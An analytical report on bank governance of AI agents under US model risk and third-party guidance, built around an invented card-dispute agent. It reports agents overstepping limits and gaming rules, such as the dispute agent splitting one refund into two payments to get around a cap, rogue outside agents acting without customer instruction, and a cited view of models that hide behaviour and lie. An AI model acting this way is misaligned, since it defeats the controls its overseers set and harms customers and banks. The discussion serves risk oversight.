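A bank can avoid model retirements and silent updates by running its own copy of a model whose weights the developer has published, and replacing it when the bank chooses. Published models are often less capable than the best rented ones, the bank has to run the computers, and it usually still cannot see the training data. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a narrow job with a refund cap.

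### The September 2026 proposal on third parties

The vendor is also a supplier, and the agencies have separate guidance on suppliers. On 11 September 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC and the National Credit Union Administration proposed to replace their 2023 guidance on third-party risk. The new guidance would also be non-binding, and the agencies would rescind the 2023 version once the new one is final. They extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The Federal Reserve gave the same extension for comments on a companion guide for community banks.

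Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) lists seven main differences from the 2023 guidance, and none of them concerns AI. In a letter carried by Targeted News Service on 4 December, Meghji, chief executive of the AI company Frontier Foundry, urged the agencies to expand the guidance to cover generative and agentic AI. Meghji has a commercial interest, but the request is reasonable because the same agencies had already left agents out of their model risk guidance.

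A foundation model vendor is a third party, so the general terms would apply to it. Under the 2023 guidance, banks are to oversee suppliers more rigorously if they support critical activities, including those that significantly affect customers. The proposal replaces that category with "higher-risk" relationships. A relationship is higher-risk if its disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of law, or is materially likely and could materially harm the bank's finances.

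The dispute agent's vendor would not meet the financial test, because a bank that earns $400 million a year can survive a backlog of card disputes. It might meet the legal test, because Regulation E generally gives a bank ten business days to investigate a debit card error, or 45 days if it provisionally credits the customer. If the vendor's service failed for three weeks and the bank had no spare clerks, the bank would start to miss deadlines unless it issued provisional credits.

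But disruption is an odd test to apply to a language model. The most worrying thing the vendor could do is replace the model with one that refuses more claims, and that wouldn't ordinarily count as a disruption because nothing would stop working.

The proposal also loosens the guidance on supplier inventories. Under the 2023 guidance, a bank should list all its third-party relationships. The agencies now say that a list "may be useful", and that banks may decide against extensive inventories of low-risk relationships, such as those for clerical work or office support. That is sensible for most office suppliers, but a program that drafts letters for clerks also looks like clerical support, and it may run on the same foundation model as the dispute agent. If the bank leaves the program off its inventory, it will not know that the two share a weakness.

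Other changes would make it easier to use vendors that disclose little. The agencies recognise that a young firm may be unable to share some information a bank requests, and would let the bank decide that other factors make up for the gap. Examiners would consider the bank's "reasonable judgment" about the risk. The draft also omits the 2023 lists of points to consider in areas such as contract negotiation and monitoring. Those lists might have helped a $5 billion bank buying its first agent, whereas a large bank has lawyers who know to ask for notice of model updates and time on the old version.

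Smaller banks already have trouble with established suppliers. On the day of the proposal, the agencies issued a statement on community banks' dealings with core service providers, the companies that run the account records of many smaller banks (Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026)). *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that regulators complain these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' due diligence. A small bank may well get its agent from its core provider, which rents the foundation model from another company. The bank would then have no contract with the company whose model decides its customers' disputes.

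In their proposal, the agencies acknowledge that banks may share the work, for example through a third-party risk consortium or a standards body. Ten banks that use the same foundation model could together pay for one thorough set of tests on it, with more influence over the vendor than any of them has alone. They would still have to test their own agents, because the same model can do well in one surrounding program and badly in another, as it did in Huyut's simulated bank. If the shared tests missed a fault in the model, all ten banks would miss it.

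Morrison Foerster expects banks to remain liable for their suppliers' actions in performing regulated banking activities, whatever the final text. A bank that wrongly refused a customer a refund could not excuse itself by blaming the vendor's update.

### Many agents on one foundation model

SR 26-2 asks banks to assess model risk both individually and in aggregate. For aggregate risk, the agencies mention interactions between models, reliance on common data, assumptions or methods, and anything else that could damage several models at once. A shared foundation model is an obvious example of the last, though footnote 3 excludes it.

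A simple calculation shows why sharing matters. Suppose each of the bank's ten agents has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more agents fail in the same month is

P(5 or more) ≈ 252 × 0.02^5 × 0.98^5 ≈ 0.0000007,

or less than one in a million. Now suppose that half of each agent's 2% comes from the foundation model, so that there is a 1% chance each month of a fault that brings down all ten. Each agent is exactly as reliable as before, and the bank still has an average of one failure every five months. But the month in which everything fails has gone from practically impossible to about once in eight years.

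Validators who examine one agent at a time cannot see this, because each agent's record is the same in both cases. The linked lists make the dependence visible if the bank also records the foundation models inside the software it buys. Its complaints system, translation service and dispute agent may come from three suppliers but use the same model. How far a bank must look into its suppliers' own suppliers is an old argument, and the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) reports that banks want clarity on the limits of their responsibility. For agents, a modest start would be to ask each supplier which foundation model it uses and whether it will tell the bank when that changes.

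Shutdown plans have a similar flaw. If settling a dispute by hand takes 15 minutes, the dispute agent's 2,000 daily cases need 500 hours of work, or about 63 clerks. The entries for this agent and the other nine might all name operations staff as the fallback. Each plan would pass its own review, but together they would fail on the first day of an outage that stopped all ten agents, because the same clerks cannot cover for all of them at once. Someone has to add up the fallback staff needed across all the entries to see whether the bank has enough people.

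The bank could instead keep a second vendor's model ready for its most important agents. That would help with outages and retirements, which usually affect one vendor at a time. The backup would need its own validation and would cost money while idle. It would give less protection against errors of judgement, since Rupawalla's four models from four companies nearly all charged the same fees twice.

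### Agents that belong to someone else

Some agents that affect a bank's customers don't belong in the bank's own inventory. For example, a debt collector that is a supplier to the bank may use an agent to write to the bank's borrowers. The bank may be held responsible for those letters, so its records should show that the collector uses an agent. Agents that customers use themselves are a separate case.

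Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an October Axios article based mostly on unnamed sources, that large US banks have found outside agents operating in customers' accounts. Usually the customer has given the agent a username and password, which most banks forbid. Some agents have also phoned call centres or taken steps that seemed independent of the customer's instructions. One bank executive told Axios that the bank struggles to tell agents apart, or to distinguish an authorised agent from one that has gained access by itself. The extent of the problem is uncertain. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

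Several banks have responded by restricting access. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call on 13 October that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent" because that was too risky for clients and the bank. *You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the bank stops third-party agents when it detects them using customers' credentials, but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, which pass account data to other firms. According to Mills, Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them, and most banks allow or are moving toward read-only access, the kind that budgeting programs such as Quicken already have.

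A ban of this kind reaches only the agents that a bank detects, and the same banks admit that detection is hard. It would be easier if agents identified themselves. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can read customers' balances and transactions through the data firm Plaid. Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing a protocol called Poppy, under which a personal agent would identify itself to a company and obtain the customer's permission. If banks adopted something like it, they could at least count the agents that identified themselves, though a thief's agent would presumably still pretend to be the customer.

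A bank can't list the agents, but it can list the channels they use to reach it and record what software may do through each. The website login, the data connection, the call centre and the dispute mailbox would each have an entry, with limits that apply no matter who or what is using the channel. The German bank Scalable Capital already works roughly like this. Since August it has let customers connect assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can analyse portfolios and place trades. Hong reports that the customer must approve each trade and that the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money.

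Login restrictions do little to keep other agents from reaching the dispute agent, because its work arrives by post and email. Regulation Z requires a card issuer to deal with a cardholder's written notice, and a bank that ignored notices because software had drafted them would probably violate it. In the inventory entry for the dispute mailbox, the bank therefore has to assume that anyone's agent may write in, any number of times.

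That undermines the bank's figure of $1 million for the most its dispute agent could pay out in a day. The figure assumed 2,000 cases at $500 each, but only the $500 was a limit, while 2,000 was just the usual number of cases. Suppose the bank has 3 million cardholders, and 3% of them acquire an agent that files one extra dispute a month. That adds 90,000 disputes a month, or 3,000 a day, and raises the maximum to $2.5 million without any change to the bank's own agent. The inventory also needs a limit on total refunds per day, after which the remaining refunds wait for a clerk.

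## Do banks treat agents as models?

The invented bank would list its dispute agent in its model inventory only if someone there had decided that it belonged. Most real banks had decided to leave simpler language-model tools out of their inventories even before the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2.

### Thirteen banks, two policies

Risk.net, a news service for risk managers, asked 13 banks how they handle large language models. It reported in April 2026 that only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated them by default. The other eleven, including Citi and JPMorgan, decided whether to validate them based on the level of risk.

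The choice matters because banks have so many of these tools. Risk.net describes hundreds if not thousands of new applications. Suppose staff at the invented bank propose 500 in a year, and a full validation takes one validator two weeks. Validating them all would take 1,000 weeks, or about 22 validators. If the bank first rates each application and validates only the riskiest tenth, it needs two or three validators. But the bank then depends on its ratings, and the people who know an application well enough to rate it are often the ones who want to launch it. If 2% of the 450 applications that skip validation should have had it, nine risky ones go live without it every year.

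The survey is small, and it covers language models in general rather than agents. It also records banks' policies, not how thoroughly they review their tools. A quick review of every tool could be weaker than a long review of the riskiest few, so the two banks with the strictest policy don't necessarily have the best-tested systems.

### The "productivity tool" label

*Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* explains that most banks classed Microsoft's Copilot and similar applications as productivity tools. SR 11-7 was about models that people use to make decisions, and an assistant that drafts emails and summarises documents arguably doesn't inform any decision in particular. The label let many banks avoid validation, so employees got the tools quickly and the banks did not have to answer hard questions about how they work.

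Bankers who defend this say generative AI is too important to adopt late and that validation would have held it up. They also argue that it is hard to backtest, as SR 11-7 called for, because backtests compare a model's past predictions with what happened and generative AI rarely gives the same answer twice. The head of AI who told Risk.net that nobody can validate a foundation model said other banks were free to try to validate one.

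The label describes the tool's effects less well. *Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking* (2025), written with the UK's SS1/23 in mind, acknowledges that these tools may not directly affect a bank's financial statements. But staff use them to process information, which can influence business decisions. For example, a loan officer might ask an assistant to summarise a long file, and the summary might omit that the borrower broke a condition of an earlier loan. The bank might then make a bad loan because of the omission, even though the assistant didn't make the lending decision.

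In the June 2026 American Banker article on regulatory silence, Chris Stanley doubts that the financial statements are safe either. Stanley writes that auditors already follow data from generative AI tools through banks' credit models and into their loan-loss reserves, the money banks set aside for loans they expect to go bad.

A bank labels a product once, but staff can keep finding new uses for it. Suppose the invented bank's dispute agent began by summarising disputes for clerks, and the bank reasonably labelled it a productivity tool. A few months later, a developer let it fill in refund forms for clerks to submit, then let it submit refunds under $50 itself. A manager then raised the limit to $500. The bank never bought or launched a new system, so no form prompted anyone to review the label.

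The people making these changes may not know that model risk rules could apply. Joe Breeden wrote in March 2025 that many of the teams adopting language models have never managed models before and are unaware of model risk requirements. A card operations team that has only ever bought software would expect a security check and perhaps a training session, but might not expect the questions a validator asks credit modellers when they change a scorecard.

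### What agents do at large banks

In a June 2026 survey by the consultancy KPMG, 51% of banks were piloting agents (Almazora, 2026, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*). KPMG helps banks decide which jobs to give agents, so it has an interest in the trend. Several large banks have publicly described what their agents may do and who has to approve it.

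| Bank | What the agents do | Approvals and limits |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | send financial advisers thousands of alerts a day, for example about an annuity that is about to mature; carry out trades and money transfers | the adviser approves the transaction first |
| BNY | write software fixes; check payment instructions | each has a human manager; a manager approves a fix before it goes in; each agent sees only the data for its own team |
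| Morgan Stanley | help advisers with routine tasks; from summer 2026, tests of assistants that talk to clients at any hour | human oversight at all times; no autonomy over portfolio decisions |

UBS's agents are the most similar to the dispute agent because they move money. The difference is the adviser, who usually knows the client and can tell whether a transfer makes sense. But the adviser's position is much like that of the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, who often approved unsafe requests when they saw only a short description. How much the adviser's approval protects UBS therefore depends on what the adviser's screen shows.

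BNY, which mainly holds and moves securities for other institutions, has gone furthest in treating agents as staff. It had 134 "digital employees" alongside about 48,100 people in February, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). Its chief executive, Robin Vince, has described one, nicknamed Payment Pete, as having a login, daily tasks, and a human manager who trains it and checks its work in something like a performance review. The limits on data access and software fixes in the table come from Fast Company's *A look at how this bank is leading the AI workforce revolution* (2025), so BNY may have changed them since.

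Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm*, a supplier's favorable account of its customer, reports nearly 140 digital employees, each a "super agent" built from several agents. An employee number is convenient for assigning responsibility for a piece of work, but it is too coarse for an inventory, because one number may cover four agents with different tools, and a fault could come from any of them.

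Goldman Sachs has worked with Anthropic to automate trade accounting and the vetting of new clients. Almazora doesn't report which approvals apply to this work.

JPMorgan's researchers described a different sort of agent in a note on 9 July. Eight agents, built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, sorted market conditions into four types, such as stagflation, and moved money between assets accordingly. In backtests over roughly two decades, all eight beat a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds after adjusting for risk. The best beat it by 0.7 percentage points a year.

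A validator of trading models would ask whether these agents had information from after the dates they were tested on. Their language models were trained on text written after most of the test period, and a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash can use information that no investor had in 2007. Unless the researchers found a way around this, the backtest overstates how well the agents would have performed. Validators call this look-ahead bias and have checked ordinary models for it for decades. A bank loses this check if nobody from its model risk team reviews an agent.

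No bank in the table has described an agent with as much autonomy as the dispute agent, which pays or refuses claims without approval. That fits the Bank of England's survey, in which very few firms gave their agents much autonomy. In public, these banks talk mostly about managers, logins and approvals, and much less about validation.

### Since the exclusion

Risk.net's *Model Risk* benchmarking study of 44 banks is the best evidence on how banks have organised themselves in 2026. It finds that banks are building generative AI governance in parallel with model risk management. Most have an AI governance committee, but ownership is split. Model risk teams are getting more AI work without extra resources. Most banks expect American supervisors to ease scrutiny of model risk and European supervisors to tighten it.

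WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one bank in five uses tools to measure whether its human reviewers are effective. Among the banks that answered, four of the six global systemically important banks (those whose failure could damage the world's financial system) do so, as do two challenger banks. These banks track figures such as how many errors reviewers detect and how often reviewers pass a case to someone senior. Most of the others trust human approval without knowing how often reviewers catch errors.

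Banks' record-keeping is also uneven. WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* reports that about half of the banks keep logs but use them mainly for audits and investigations. Only one, a specialist European lender, records and reviews every prompt and output. Missing logs may not matter much for a tool that tidies up emails, but without them the bank could not discover that the dispute agent was splitting refunds into two payments, and it would struggle to show a regulator why the agent had refused a claim.

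Banks are further along with testing. *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely* reports that almost a third of banks have partly automated this testing. A second language model can grade the results, but few banks let it approve a system without a person.

European banks have also changed their policies before building the means to apply them. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports a survey in which 32% of banks had changed their definition of a model to account for generative AI and 29% had updated their governance. Only 18% had specific standards for validating such systems, 25% had a dedicated validation team, and 4% had built dedicated tools. Nearly all of the published percentages would fit a sample of 28 banks, and if so, the 4% is a single bank. McKinsey sells help with these problems, but its figures agree with Risk.net's.

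Some banks have tightened access to AI since April. Goldman Sachs had encouraged bankers and traders to write their own applications with AI coding tools, but now restricts the tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, citing productivity and risk management, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). BNY lets staff across the bank build applications on a platform it controls, which now runs more than 400 AI-enabled solutions. The Japanese bank MUFG built its own alternative to a commercial coding agent. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds each developer responsible for the code they submit.

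These software decisions also affect model risk. If a trader uses a coding agent to write a program that prices options, the program is a model under SR 26-2, whether a person or an agent wrote it. A hundred traders could produce a hundred unregistered pricing models in a month. Goldman's restriction prevents most of that, and BNY's platform should at least let the bank see what its staff have made.

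Several large American banks have also limited outside agents' access to customers' accounts. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) cites six people who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. So banks and regulators have been more cautious since the exclusion than the text of SR 26-2 might have suggested. There is no good evidence yet on whether banks that used to validate their language models have stopped.

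### Whose job is an agent?

The split among departments that Risk.net found reflects a disagreement over what kind of risk AI is. WatersTechnology's *Banks split over AI risk management* describes one camp that treats AI as a model risk for specialised teams and another that sees it as an enterprise risk for senior leaders. At the time of that article, the model teams had the advantage.

The first camp argues that banks should use their existing model risk teams to oversee AI agents. These teams include validators who are independent of the developers, keep an inventory of models, and are used to telling business units that their systems aren't ready. Joe Breeden thinks existing principles can cover language models if banks rethink their measures and priorities. Banks can test systems that answer from a fixed collection of documents with methods similar to the traditional ones.

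*Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, a paper in the Journal of Risk Model Validation, tries this out on sanctions screening, in which a bank checks names and payments against lists of people it may not deal with. It extends SR 11-7 by measuring how much a system's answers vary with the wording of the prompt, how stable they are, and how closely they match human judgement. In the case study, generative AI improved precision and made screening easier to audit under existing governance. Screening is a favourable case, however, because the output is close to a yes or a no and the system doesn't write to the customer.

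The strongest objection to the first camp is cost and delay. EMARKETER's *Banks’ AI adoption is moving faster than their guardrails* reports a Wolters Kluwer study in which 36.1% of banking professionals named model governance and validation as the main barrier to scaling AI safely, far more than named any other barrier. The banks in Risk.net's study complained that their lower-risk models already get too many reviews. In McKinsey's survey, the number of validations had grown by more than 10% in a year, and about 80% of banks expected more models to need validation. A validation team with that workload will either delay agents or approve them with too little scrutiny.

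How much a delay costs depends on how good the agent is. Settling 2,000 disputes by hand takes 500 hours a day, which at $40 an hour comes to $20,000. The dispute agent saves that but, on the earlier assumption that it wrongly pays 5% of claims at an average of $150, loses $15,000. If clerks never paid a claim wrongly, the bank would gain $5,000 a day from the agent, and a 90-day validation would cost it

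90 × $5,000 = $450,000.

If the validators discovered the problem with undated evidence and halved the wrong payments, the bank would save $7,500 a day and recover the cost of the delay in 60 days. Clerks also pay some claims wrongly. If their rate is 2%, the agent's advantage rises to $11,000 a day and the delay costs $990,000, which takes 132 days to recover. Validation still pays for itself within the year, even without counting the customers the agent would have wrongly refused. The result differs for a tool that drafts memos, because validators have little to find.

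The second camp argues that most of what can go wrong with an agent has nothing to do with statistics. Someone has to decide what the agent may access, write the contract with the vendor, keep its records and deal with complaints. The American Banker opinion piece that complains of unanswered questions assigns oversight of agents to every existing governance department, including records management, procurement, legal and internal audit. McKinsey similarly treats model risk management as one part of a wider framework that also covers cyber, IT, legal and regulatory risk.

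People in this camp often compare agents with staff. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) wants banks to work out how much to delegate, what an error would cause, and who can intervene, as a sensible manager would with a new employee. The officials who spoke to Alexander likewise want firms to assign responsibility for a whole process, as they would have before using generative AI in it.

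The comparison with staff is useful for logins, permissions and managers, but it doesn't account for how many more decisions an agent makes. A clerk who spends 15 minutes on each dispute settles 32 a day, or about 7,000 in a working year. The dispute agent settles that many in three and a half days. If a clerk has one performance review a year, the agent would need about two a week to get the same attention per decision. Unlike a clerk's judgement, the agent's can also change overnight because of a vendor update.

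In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional body for technology auditors, says that control testing normally examines individual steps, such as whether a payment matches its authorisation. With agents, he says, auditors must also test the whole sequence, including paths nobody expected. He would reassess controls whenever a company changes the model, the prompt, a tool or the agent's mandate, with more effort for riskier changes. Validators do much the same when a model changes, so auditors and validators may disagree more about who does the work than about what it involves.

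The second camp is most exposed to gaps between departments. At the invented bank, security would check the agent's login, compliance its letter templates, and procurement the vendor's contract, while card operations would watch the cost per case. A validator would ask in the first week whether the agent should accept an undated screenshot. These departments could all do their jobs well without asking, because none of them tests the quality of the agent's judgements.

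The American Banker piece argues that committees don't guarantee good oversight, noting that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had an internal audit department. The comparison is loose, because executives at both companies committed fraud and a bank with a badly tested agent usually hasn't. The piece also proposes a better, practical test, which is that a bank should be able to name the one person accountable for each agent in a critical process without phoning anyone first.

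The third camp thinks that agents need a discipline of their own. In Energy Risk's *Treat AI models as would-be hackers, says quant*, Alexander Sokol, founder of the risk software company CompatibL, describes "adversarial model risk", in which the model itself hides its behaviour and lies. A risk manager's article for Risk.net, *AI risk management and the shift to capability control*, proposes treating validation as the control of capabilities. A personal blog post, *From Model Risk to Agent Risk*, argues that a bank should govern the autonomy it has delegated so that results stay within its policy and risk appetite over time, instead of trying to prove that a system is safe at one moment.

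These brief statements come from people with products or ideas to promote, but the problem they describe is real. Unlike a credit scorecard, the dispute agent looked for a way around its limits, sending $350 twice to give a customer the right amount. Validators check whether answers are right, and operational risk staff check whether people and systems follow procedures. Neither group is used to a system that follows every rule it can detect but defeats the purpose of one.

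Networks of agents strengthen this case. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner and a validator, but one agent's output can be another's input, so an error may pass through agents with several owners. American Banker cites Galileo AI, a company that sells monitoring tools, which found that one compromised agent had "poisoned" 87% of later decisions within four hours. That figure means little without knowing how the agents were connected and whether anything checked what passed between them. The invented bank could get its own figure by feeding false fraud scores to the dispute agent in a simulation and counting how many refunds change.

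The objection to a new discipline is that it creates another department with its own boundaries. Banks have already tried something similar. CIO Dive reported that 41 of 50 large banks had dedicated AI governance staff in late 2024, up from 31 a year earlier, and that 33 had an executive in such a role, up from 15. Risk.net's study still found fragmented ownership in 2026, so hiring specialists evidently didn't settle who decides. A new team would also need people who understand both banking law and how language models fail, and the obvious recruits would be the bank's validators, security engineers and compliance lawyers.

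For the dispute agent, the best arrangement is probably to make the head of card operations accountable for everything it does, and to have the model risk team test its judgement and keep the power to block its launch. Most of this arrangement comes from the second camp, but the independent test comes from the first. It would not work if the model risk team could test the agent only when asked.

### Why validate when nobody requires it?

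Patrick Harker responds to the exclusion by arguing that examiners don't need new rules. According to American Banker's profile *Patrick T. Harker*, he led the Philadelphia Fed from 2015 to 2025, which covers two thirds of the life of SR 11-7. He published the argument on 25 September 2026, nine days after state regulators released their examination guide and six weeks before the OCC released its framework. Both documents support the claim that examiners have a template, though neither existed when the agencies wrote the exclusion.

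Even without a rule on agents, an examiner at the hypothetical bank can ask who owns the dispute agent, read its tests, and review a sample of 50 refusals with a compliance lawyer. If five of the refusal letters violate Regulation Z, the bank must correct the violations whether or not the agent is a model.

Banks may learn to fill in templates without controlling what their agents do. American Banker distinguishes an instruction, such as a policy that bans unapproved tools, from evidence that people follow it and consequences if they don't. Templates mostly collect instructions. The invented bank could hand over an AI policy, committee minutes and a list of approved tools, all in good order, while its agent kept paying for undated screenshots.

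Banks made the same complaint about SR 11-7. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, asked the agencies to stop automatically covering low-risk and advisory AI tools, adopt adaptive controls for generative and agentic AI, and focus on real-world results instead of procedural checklists, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. SR 26-2 excludes agents, which goes beyond the first request, but it describes no controls for them, so the second request was not met. The third is hard to meet for the dispute agent because the bank often can't tell whether the agent's decisions were right.

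Chris Stanley makes a different case to banks, describing three employees. One uses a personal AI tool the bank doesn't know about. Another uses the approved tool and assumes the hard work of governance is over. The third questions each output, notes its faults and thinks about who will receive it. Stanley wants banks to build their programmes around the third person and to remember a few basics, namely what the risk is, where the output goes and who is accountable.

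Stanley also concedes that fully validating these tools before launch is "nearly impossible", because vendors keep updating them and users keep finding new purposes for them. Going without them is also risky. Anthropic's Mythos model can find software vulnerabilities at machine speed, and criminals probably have similar tools and no validation cycle. A bank is more exposed while it holds back a defensive tool until validators finish a process designed for loan-loss models.

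That is a good argument for speed in cyber defence, where each day of waiting leaves the bank open to attack, but a poor one for the dispute agent, because clerks already do that job. More generally, Stanley's position gives a bank no way of knowing when it has done enough. If existing expectations still apply but nobody has written down what they mean for agents, a careful bank will do too much, and a careless one will believe that it has complied. The third employee doesn't solve this either, because someone with 150 cases to get through in a shift will eventually start behaving like the second.

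American Banker goes further and suggests that the agencies' silence may bind banks anyway. It cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act defines a rule very broadly, and the finding meant that the agencies should have sent the guidance to Congress. The finding didn't make the guidance compulsory for banks, so it helps little in predicting what examiners will demand under SR 26-2.

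Krishan Sharma of Citi, which was among the eleven banks that decide by risk, makes the most direct case for continuing validation. In a paper published in the Journal of Operational Risk on 27 March, three weeks before the exclusion, Sharma recommends classing generative AI as a model and proposes six pillars for governing it. Sharma doesn't claim that validators can examine these systems as fully as deterministic ones, and adds other safeguards, including a library of approved prompts and a person in the loop, which Sharma calls "the single most important control" against invented facts.

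Prompt approval and human review both suit an assistant better than an agent. A bank can approve the twenty prompts its analysts use to summarise company reports, but it can't approve in advance what a customer will write to the dispute agent, and the customer's email is part of the agent's input, just like the bank's own instructions. Human review would help, but four in five banks don't formally measure whether their reviewers catch anything. Sharma recommends classifying these systems as models, but the testing behind that recommendation remains confidential, so other banks can't judge how strong the evidence is.

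Risk.net itself argues that if a bank stopped validating generative AI now, it would have to rebuild that work later, after its validators had moved to other jobs. Supervisors often let banks develop their own methods for a new risk and then turn the common practice into guidance, as they did with SR 11-7. Several large banks already validate generative AI voluntarily, so supervisors could easily come to expect it, and experienced model risk managers think separate guidance is coming.

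The objection is that the bank would be paying now to comply with a rule that regulators may never issue. The agencies' 2021 request for comments on AI has led to no joint guidance, and most banks in Risk.net's study expect American scrutiny to ease. A bank with 500 new applications a year could reasonably decide that a forecast about regulators doesn't justify keeping 22 validators busy.

The forecast matters much less for an agent that pays customers. On the figures above, the hypothetical bank recovers the cost of validating the dispute agent in about two to four months, whatever the agencies do. It would be hard to say the same of most of the other 499 applications, and a bank that validated all 500 to the same standard would probably get to the dispute agent late.

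## How could the rules be extended, and would the proposals work?

A bank that can't validate 500 applications to the same standard has to work out which could do the most harm. In 2026, researchers and practitioners proposed several ways to measure and limit the risk of agents. Most of these proposals keep the inventory, risk tiers and independent reviewer from model risk management, but change what the reviewer measures or what the bank does when something fails. Nearly all the evidence for them comes from mathematics and simulation.

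### Measuring an agent's risk like a loan's

Of the proposals, Nagaraj and Lee's keeps the most of the existing rules. In their comparison, the inventory, the review of conceptual soundness and the division of work between business units, independent risk staff and auditors still apply to agents. Effective challenge and monitoring apply only partly, because attackers adapt and vendors change their models. Their main addition is the loan-style formula introduced earlier, which multiplies the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its blast radius.

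They define the probability by counting the steps at which the agent could do harm before a person checks its work:

probability of harmful action = 1 − (1 − h)^T,

where h is the chance of harm at each such step and T is the number of steps. Suppose five of the dispute agent's 20 steps could lead to a wrong refund, and each does so 0.02% of the time. The probability is then about 0.1% a case, far better than the 5% assumed earlier. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling T more than doubles the probability, but their formula gives slightly less than double.

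Severity depends on how much the bank can recover:

severity = magnitude × (1 − recoverability).

Recoverability is the chance that the bank detects an error in time, multiplied by the chance that it can then correct it. If the bank detects half of its wrong refunds in time and recovers the money in 80% of those cases, recoverability is 40% and the bank loses the money on the other 60%. The blast radius of a single wrong refund is the $500 cap.

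Expected harm is therefore

0.001 × 0.60 × $500 = $0.30 a case,

or $600 a day over 2,000 cases. That is roughly the daily cost of two clerks. The bank can use the figure to compare agents, and to compare remedies for one agent. Halving the refund cap would halve the expected harm, for example, and so would halving the error rate.

The figure depends on the accuracy of the three estimates behind it. A test of about 3,000 cases with no errors would support the 0.1%, but only for disputes like the ones tested. If a fraudster learns that the agent accepts undated screenshots, all three estimates change at once. Wrong refunds become more likely, the money leaves the account before anyone notices, and the exposure exceeds $500 if the agent can be persuaded to pay twice. Banks call this wrong-way risk, and multiplying three averages does not account for it.

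Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of an invented customer service agent, with attacks in 3% of them. Multiplying the averages gave a simple estimate of $838 in expected loss per session, but the true average was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. A real bank should also expect the simple estimate to be too low, but not necessarily by the same factor of 2.1, because Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs to illustrate the effect.

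### When every case fails together

The $600 is an average, and two very different agents can have the same average. Suppose the first makes about two unrelated mistakes a day. The bank loses around $600 on a typical day and an average of only about $2,000 on the worst 1% of days.

The other agent makes no mistakes at all until the vendor releases a faulty update, which happens on one day in 1,000. That day it pays every claim wrongly, and the bank loses

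2,000 × 0.60 × $500 = $600,000.

Spread over 1,000 days, that is again $600 a day. But the worst 1% of days now cost $60,000 on average, because the faulty update falls on one of those ten days.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result. As the number of agents sharing a fault grows, the average loss per agent in the worst cases approaches

M × p / (1 − τ) + μ,

where M is the loss per agent when the shared fault occurs, p is the probability of the fault, τ marks where the worst cases begin (0.99 for the worst 1%), and μ is the average loss from unrelated mistakes. The formula holds when the fault is rarer than the worst cases being averaged. Treating each dispute as a separate agent gives $300 × 0.001 / 0.01, or $30 a case, which is 100 times the expected loss. The number of cases does not appear in the formula, so a bank can't dilute the risk by handling more of them.

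In their simulation, the buffer needed to cover all but the worst 1% of recoverable losses was $2,245 for a single agent. It fell to $153 per agent with 256 independent agents, but only to $782 per agent when all 256 used the same foundation model.

Their remedy is to reduce the shared dependence in advance. This is difficult. If the invented bank split its disputes between two vendors, the worst day would cost $300,000 instead of $600,000, but such losses would happen about twice as often, and the worst 1% of days would still cost $60,000 on average. Limiting each update to 100 disputes on its first day would do more, since a fault that showed up that day would cost at most $30,000. A ceiling on total daily refunds would limit losses whatever the cause.

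A bank that earns $400 million a year can absorb a $600,000 loss. The shared fault matters more to supervisors because the same update could reach fifty banks at once. Nobody has yet calibrated the formulas to a real deployment, and Nagaraj and Lee describe that as the main unsolved problem.

### Blocking the agents downstream

Nagaraj also co-wrote *Recursive Governance*, which deals with agents that use one another's output. It keeps the inventory, the risk tiers and validation before use, but turns the inventory into software that prevents any agent not recorded as validated from starting.

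The framework sets tiers with a score:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools.

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. Each tool adds from 0.5 points for reading internal data to 5 points for an action that can't be undone, and all tools together can add at most 20. A score of 28.5 or more puts an agent in the top tier, and a score below 15.2 puts it in the bottom one.

The dispute agent has two search tools, a refund tool and an email tool, which total 11 points if the bank counts refunds and emails as irreversible. Its autonomy is 4, because people see only the exceptions. With an impact of 6 it scores 18.8, which puts it in the middle tier, although the OCC's criteria pointed to the top one. Even with the maximum impact of 10 it would score 28.4, just below the top tier. Connecting it to the fraud model, one more read-only tool, would then raise the score to 28.6 and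 move it into the top tier. The paper's proof shows only that extra tools alone can't move an agent out of the bottom tier, although the paper says they can never raise an agent's tier. A bank that adopted the score would have to set its own cut-offs.

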